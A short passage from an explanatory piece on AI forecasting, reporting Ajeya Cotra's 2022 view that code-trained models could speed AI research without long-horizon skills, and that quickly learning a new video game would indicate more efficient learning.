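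Cotra answered in 2022 that the first transformative systems might not need this ability, because a model trained on large amounts of code could speed up AI research while working on familiar kinds of problem. This makes long-horizon training less important to the forecast, but it doesn't reduce the training needed to learn the skill. Cotra also said it would be evidence of more efficient learning if a model trained on a number of video games could then learn to play a new one reasonably well after a few hours of practice.
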